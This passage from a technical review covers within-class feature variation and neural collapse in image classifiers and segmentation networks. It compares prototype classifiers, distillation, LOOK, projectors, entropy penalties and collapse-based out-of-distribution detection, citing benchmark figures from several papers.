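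On ADE20K, a SegFormer network reached 45.5 mIoU with one prototype per class, 46.0 with five and 46.4 with ten. Using twenty or fifty brought little or no further improvement. The extra prototypes helped only when combined with the losses that shape the features. With ten prototypes but neither added loss, mIoU was 45.0, about the same as the ordinary classifier's 45.1. Adding only the loss that separates clusters raised it to 45.9, and adding only the loss that compacts them raised it to 45.4.

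The full method improved four networks by 0.6 to 1.5 points across ADE20K, Cityscapes and COCO-Stuff. The improvement was larger with many classes. On an 847-class version of ADE20K, mIoU rose from 16.5 to 19.4. With only one prototype per class it reached 18.1, so more than half of this gain didn't depend on representing variation within classes.

These results are compatible with those of *CAR*. Neither method needs all the original variation. The prototype method lets a class have several typical appearances but removes differences between pixels that share one.

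### Copying a teacher's variation

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *Intra-class Feature Variation Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2020), Wang, Zhou and colleagues train the student to imitate the teacher's within-class variation too. For every pixel, they compute the cosine similarity between its features and the mean features of its class. The student learns to match the teacher's map of these similarities.

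The teacher was a PSPNet segmentation network with a ResNet-101 backbone, and the student had a ResNet-18 backbone. On the Cityscapes validation set, the student scored 69.10 mIoU without distillation and 72.47 with two standard forms of distillation. Adding the cosine maps raised the score to 74.54, compared with 78.56 for the teacher. On Pascal VOC, the complete method raised a ResNet-18 student from 70.78 to 74.05.

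This isn't evidence that more variation helps, because the loss rewards matching the teacher, whether the student has to spread its features out or draw them together. The maps also record how far each pixel is from the class centre but not in which direction. In the example above, faces and coats both have a cosine of 0.8 with the class centre, so they have the same value in the map.

Later distillation methods emphasise compact classes instead. Karine, Napoléon and Jridi (2024), in *I2CKD*, pull the student's mean for each class towards the teacher's mean for that class and away from the means of other classes. They describe this as minimising within-class variance, but a loss on class means does not directly constrain the spread of individual pixels. *Classifier Enhancement Using Extended Context and Domain Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also trains the student to match the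 teacher's within-class variance, measured on the networks' outputs, on the grounds that compact classes have wider margins. This would make the student's classes more compact only if the teacher's were already more compact than the student's.

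## How can training preserve within-class variation, and what does that cost?

Besides lowering the softmax temperature or mixing in a self-supervised loss, training can preserve within-class variation by letting a class form several clusters, putting extra layers between the encoder and the loss, starting from a network trained without labels, or pushing neighbouring features apart. In the experiments below, these methods reduce source accuracy by at most about two percentage points. They help much more when the features are frozen than when the network is fine-tuned, and the extra layers may explain much of the gain credited to other changes. More collapse can also be useful, mainly for detecting inputs from unknown classes.

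### A nearest-neighbour rule

A linear classifier has one weight vector per class, so cross-entropy pulls the features of all dog images in the same direction. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Supervised Pre-Training for Better Downstream Transferring*, replaced this classifier with a nearest-neighbour rule. Their method, LOOK (leave-one-out k-nearest-neighbour), only requires that most of the images closest to a dog image in feature space also show dogs, so huskies and poodles can form separate clusters.

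Each training step has three parts:

1. A queue holds the features of 65,536 recent training images, about 66 for each ImageNet class. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes them, which keeps old and new entries comparable.
2. For training image $i$, the algorithm finds the set $N_k(i)$ of the $k$ entries with the most similar features. The queue normally doesn't contain image $i$ itself, hence "leave-one-out".
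3. The encoder's weights change to reduce the loss

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in N_k(i),\,y_j=y_i}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$.

If all neighbours are equally similar, the fraction is the share with the correct label. A husky with 30 dogs and 10 wolves among its neighbours has a loss of $-\log 0.75\approx0.29$. If all 40 are dogs, the loss is zero, even if all of them are huskies and the poodles lie far away. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps pulling huskies and poodles closer together.

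The number of neighbours falls from 400 to 40 during training. At first the list can hold every dog image in the queue, and the loss tends to pull the whole class together. By the end the list can hold only some of those images.

Feng and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and fitted linear probes on nine downstream datasets. With strong augmentation, mean probe accuracy was 67.6% for cross-entropy and 78.6% for LOOK. The gain was 25 points on Cars (46.5% to 71.9%) but only 1.5 points on Pets, whose classes overlap with ImageNet's. With full fine-tuning instead of linear probes, the mean gain fell to 0.7 points.

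They also measured the average cosine distance between images of the same class and between images of different classes. With 1,000 classes, the ratio of the first to the second nearly equals $1-R^2$, so a higher ratio means less collapse.

| Training | Distance within classes | Distance between classes | Ratio | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 0.328 | 0.819 | 0.40 | 63.3% |
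| Cross-entropy | 0.275 | 0.549 | 0.50 | 67.6% |
| MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 0.438 | 0.736 | 0.60 | 73.9% |
| SimSiam (no labels) | 0.398 | 0.574 | 0.69 | 75.9% |
| LOOK | 0.576 | 0.749 | 0.77 | 78.6% |

Ranking the five networks by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by transfer accuracy, but ranking them by within-class distance alone does not. The networks also differ in training length and architecture, so the matching order doesn't show that the ratio causes the differences in transfer accuracy.

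The neighbour rule itself probably doesn't produce most of LOOK's gain. Mean accuracy was still 77.5% with $k$ fixed at 800, twelve times the number of queue entries per class, where a single cluster can never fill the neighbour list. LOOK also places a small network, called a projector, between the encoder and the loss, which the cross-entropy baseline lacked. In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) retrained LOOK and a cross-entropy network, each with a one-hidden-layer projector and the same kind of augmentation. The two transferred almost equally well, with mean log odds over 13 datasets of 1.195 for LOOK and 1.189 for cross-entropy.

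The same study gives the clearest estimate of how much accuracy LOOK loses. A linear classifier on LOOK features reached 78.0% on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for ordinary softmax training with similar augmentation. The original paper's figures of 73.2% for LOOK and 75.5% for cross-entropy are not comparable, because it used a nearest-neighbour classifier for LOOK and a linear one for cross-entropy.

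### Extra layers that absorb the collapse

A projector between the encoder and the classifier allows features to collapse after the encoder instead of inside it. For example, if the encoder gives huskies and poodles different features, the projector can still map both to the same point, producing the compact "dog" class that lowers the loss. Removing the projector after training then leaves an encoder that still separates the breeds. The encoder may still discard such differences during training, but it doesn't have to do so to lower the loss.

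Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the projector matter, using their transfer from living things to man-made objects. The full projector, two linear layers with batch normalisation and a ReLU between them, raised probe accuracy from 55.9% to 62.5%. A single linear layer raised it only to 56.6%. Two linear layers gave 61.0% with only batch normalisation between them and 60.1% with only a ReLU.

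Batch normalisation and a ReLU reached 60.5% even without a linear layer, adding only about 4,000 parameters. This may be because batch normalisation centres each feature and the ReLU then sets low values to zero. Differences among images with low values of a feature therefore do not affect the loss, and the encoder can keep them. This can't be the whole explanation, because batch normalisation between two linear layers helped just as much without a ReLU.

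Sariyildiz and colleagues measured how much source accuracy is lost when projectors are made deeper. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 100 epochs, most of them with multi-crop augmentation, which takes one large and eight small crops from each image. The transfer score in the table is the mean log odds of linear-probe accuracy on 13 datasets. A score of 1.23 corresponds to about 77% accuracy, and 1.33 to about 79%.

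| Loss | Multi-crop | Hidden layers in projector | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | no projector | 76.4% | 1.08 |
| Softmax | yes | no projector | 78.9% | 1.23 |
| Cosine softmax | no | no projector | 76.6% | 0.10 |
| Cosine softmax | yes | no projector | 79.7% | 0.25 |
| Cosine softmax | yes | 1 | 79.8% | 1.15 |
| Cosine softmax | yes | 2 | 78.6% | 1.31 |
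| Cosine softmax | yes | 3 | 77.5% | 1.33 |

With cosine softmax, adding a first hidden layer to the projector greatly improves transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Cosine softmax normalises features before comparing them with the class vectors, and it discourages them from spreading away from the direction of their own class vector. With a projector, those features are the projector's output rather than the encoder's, so the encoder's output is free to vary within each class.

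Much of this gain only reverses damage done by cosine softmax. Ordinary softmax without a projector has a transfer score of 1.23, higher than cosine softmax with one hidden layer. Compared with ordinary softmax, a projector with three hidden layers raises the transfer score by 0.10 but lowers ImageNet performance by 1.4 points. The projector method of Wang and colleagues, retrained with multi-crop, scored 1.19, no better than ordinary softmax. Their own experiments found a much larger benefit, but with a different recipe and up to 300 epochs of training. How much a projector helps therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training.

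A wider projector has a similar but weaker effect. Widening a single hidden layer from 512 to 8,192 units raised the transfer score from 0.82 to 1.22 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to 79.4%. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained each network only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet may be noise.

They also replaced the learned class vectors with the average projector output of recent images, about eight per class. With three hidden layers, this network reached 78.0% on ImageNet and a transfer score of 1.36. The self-supervised method DINO reached 74.8% and 1.26 with the same architecture. Training with labels therefore doesn't have to make features less transferable than training without them.

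Within-class variation explains only part of these results. In four networks trained with cosine softmax, projectors and multi-crop both improved transfer, although projectors increased the average distance between normalised features of the same ImageNet class and multi-crop reduced it. On the downstream datasets, the researchers found no strong correlation between within-class distance and accuracy. Features with fewer near-zero values transferred better, and projectors made near-zero values much rarer.

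### Starting from a network trained without labels

In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) started with encoders trained without labels, instead of protecting variation during supervised training. They then added a classifier and trained both on ImageNet labels, updating the encoder once for every $T$ classifier updates. With $T=1$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with a very large $T$ it approaches a linear probe. With a moderate $T$, the classifier does most of the adapting and the encoder changes slowly.

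A ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method SwAV reached 72.0% on ImageNet before this second stage and 78.1% after it, with $T=4$. A network trained with labels from the start reached 78.7%. Linear probes on 14 downstream datasets averaged 77.6% for the two-stage network and 75.5% for the supervised one. Starting from DINO instead of SwAV gave 77.5% on ImageNet and 78.3% on the downstream datasets. Compared with the supervised network, the method therefore lost about one point of accuracy on ImageNet and gained two to three points on the downstream datasets.

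The drop in accuracy was larger on Stanford Dogs, a dataset drawn from ImageNet. The supervised network reached 90.4% there, while the SwAV network reached 87.0% with $T=4$ and 91.1% with $T=1$. Slow updates improved accuracy on new classes but reduced it on familiar ones.

Much of the advantage remained after full fine-tuning, which was not true of most other methods. The SwAV network with $T=4$ averaged 85.7% over the same 14 datasets, compared with 84.5% for the supervised network. But the method depends on a good starting network. Networks that started from MoCo-v2 transferred worse than the supervised network in linear probes, whether $T$ was 1 or 4. For vision transformers, $T=1$ worked best, so slow updates had no benefit.

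Nayman and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, which they measure on the network's weights. For one measure, they group similar filters in each layer and divide the number of groups by the number of filters. Across 40 networks, the product of this diversity score and ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with transfer accuracy after fine-tuning. The score doesn't measure within-class variation, because it is calculated without images. They also note that a network could raise its diversity without behaving differently, for example by pointing filters with almost no weight in new directions.

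### Spreading the encoder and collapsing the projector

A more direct approach is to penalise features that lie close together. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, do this in the encoder and encourage collapse in the projector. They use the encoder's features for transfer and the projector's output to recognise inputs from unknown classes.

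The penalty comes from entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. If every class shrinks to a point, the entropy of the features goes to minus infinity, so keeping entropy high prevents complete collapse. A standard estimate of entropy uses the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour. For a batch of $N$ images with normalised encoder features $\bar z_n$, the full loss is

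$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\ne n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy with label smoothing and $\alpha=0.05$. The batches of 512 images contain about five images for each of the 100 source classes. Once classes start to collapse, an image's nearest neighbour is usually another member of its class, and the penalty pushes the two apart. The pressure is gentle at first, since shrinking all nearest-neighbour distances tenfold adds only $0.05\ln10\approx0.12$ to the loss.

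The penalty doesn't use labels or distinguish useful differences from useless ones. As with Xu and Liu's penalty on similarity, a larger spread therefore doesn't guarantee better features.

The projector has two layers with fixed simplex ETF weights, and its output vector has unit length. Training updates only the encoder and the final classifier. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the convolutional encoders with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

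The networks were trained on ImageNet-100 for 100 epochs and tested on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the new classes. For detection, the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, and the result is the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. An uninformative score would give 95%. The fuzziness values in the table have been divided by the number of classes.

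| Network | Features | Fuzziness | Transfer error | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary training | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17 | new method, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | new method, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary training | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | new method, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | new method, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
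| ViT-Tiny | ordinary training | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | new method, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | new method, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three architectures, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder of the same network, detects unfamiliar images better and transfers worse. Compared with ordinary training, the new method lowers transfer error by 7.7 points for VGG17 and 1.7 points for ResNet-18, but barely lowers it for ViT-Tiny. It raises error on the source classes by only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

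The entropy penalty is not the main reason for VGG17's better transfer. When the method used batch normalisation instead of group normalisation, transfer error was 52.0%, higher than with ordinary training. Switching to group normalisation lowered the error by 10.1 points, more than the full method's improvement over ordinary training.

Fuzziness also predicts transfer poorly across training methods. When Harun and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error in VGG17, the encoder's fuzziness hardly changed (from 2.18 to 2.27), but its transfer error rose from 41.9% to 59.6%. In ViT-Tiny, the method more than doubled the encoder's fuzziness without improving transfer.

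### Detecting inputs from unknown classes

Collapse should help a network detect unfamiliar images, because compact classes leave more empty space between them and an image of an unknown animal is then more likely to land away from every class. In VGG17, Harun and colleagues found that a layer's degree of collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with how well it detected unfamiliar images and −0.60 with how well it transferred. They calculated both correlations across layers of this one kind of network on four datasets, after rescaling the errors so that each dataset's best layer scored 0 and its worst scored 1.

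Layers differ in much more than collapse, since deeper ones are also more specialised for the source classes. Across networks, more collapse doesn't always go with accepting fewer unfamiliar images. The ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the new method's encoder but accepts more unfamiliar images. It accepts 94.9% of them, which is no better than guessing, so it is a weak baseline. The evidence for the fixed projector is better because it comes from a direct comparison, in which replacing a trainable projector with a fixed one lowered fuzziness from 0.50 to 0.39 and the share of accepted unfamiliar images from 74.0% to 65.1%.

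Other detectors use the geometry of collapsed classes without changing the training. A common one computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $h$ to each class mean,

$$d_c=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

which measures distance relative to the spread within classes. It treats an image as unfamiliar if even the nearest class is far away. *MahaVar* adds a second signal, the variance of $d_c$ across classes. Its score is

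$$S=-\min_c d_c+\alpha\operatorname{Var}_c(d_c),$$

and a low score marks an image as unfamiliar. This "class-wise variance" is not within-class variation, because it describes how the distances from a single image differ between classes.

For example, suppose four class means form a simplex ETF, each a distance $K$ from the others, and we use squared Euclidean distances. An image exactly at its class mean has squared distances of 0, $K^2$, $K^2$ and $K^2$ to the four means, with a variance of $3K^4/16$. An image at the centre is equally far from all four means, so its variance is zero.

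The paper proves that familiar images must have high variance if their classes are compact. With 1,000 classes and every image within $0.1K$ of its class mean, the variance is at least 74% of its value under full collapse. If the images are only within $0.3K$, this lower bound falls to 33%.

On ImageNet, the added term reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 47.4% to 44.7%, averaged over three architectures. Using the variance alone, the detector accepted 88.9%. The gain was smallest for a vision transformer with 768 features, which is too few for 1,000 class means to form a simplex ETF. The experiments used existing networks, so they show that the geometry is useful for detection but don't establish whether further collapse would improve it.

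### Fixed classifiers for unbalanced data

Collapse towards a fixed simplex ETF may also help when some classes have far fewer examples than others. The gradient of cross-entropy on the weight vector of class $k$ is

$$\nabla_{w_k}L=\frac1N\sum_i\big(q_k(i)-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\big)h_i,$$

where $q_k(i)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 dogs, 1,000 cats, 10 otters and 10 badgers. The same 2,000 dogs and cats push both rare weight vectors away, while only ten images of its own class pull on each. The vectors for otters and badgers can therefore end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

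If the weight vectors are fixed as a simplex ETF, the best features for an example in the unconstrained features model depend only on its own loss and penalty, not on how many examples its class has. Because the simplex ETF treats all classes alike, each class collapses to its own point, and these points are evenly spaced even when some classes are rare.

In practice, ten images of otters still give an encoder little information about what new otters look like. In segmentation, Zhong and colleagues found that fixed class vectors helped rare classes when used in an additional loss but lowered accuracy when used as the final layer. On ImageNet, where classes are nearly balanced, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained six networks with fixed, randomly chosen orthogonal class vectors. None improved on the team's best combinations of source accuracy and transfer.

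### Choosing a method by purpose

- Same classes at deployment: choose the network by its accuracy on held-out images, since collapse of the source classes does little harm here. Cosine softmax with multi-crop and a one-hidden-layer projector is a strong option for ResNet-50s. It reached 79.8% on ImageNet, and 80.2% with class averages instead of learned class vectors.
- Frozen features for new classes: start with ordinary softmax and multi-crop, then try a projector with two or three hidden layers and use the encoder's output. Compare the candidates, including self-supervised encoders, with linear probes on the new task, because no measure of source collapse predicts transfer reliably across training methods.
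- Full fine-tuning: with plenty of labelled data, the pre-training loss matters little. With few labels, it matters more. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on 15% of the Cars training images, LOOK reached 46.8% and cross-entropy 41.2%. With all the images, the gap was 1.5 points.
- Detection of unfamiliar inputs: use a strongly collapsed layer, such as the output of a fixed projector, or a detector based on distances to the class means. If the same network also has to learn new classes, take the features for that from the encoder.
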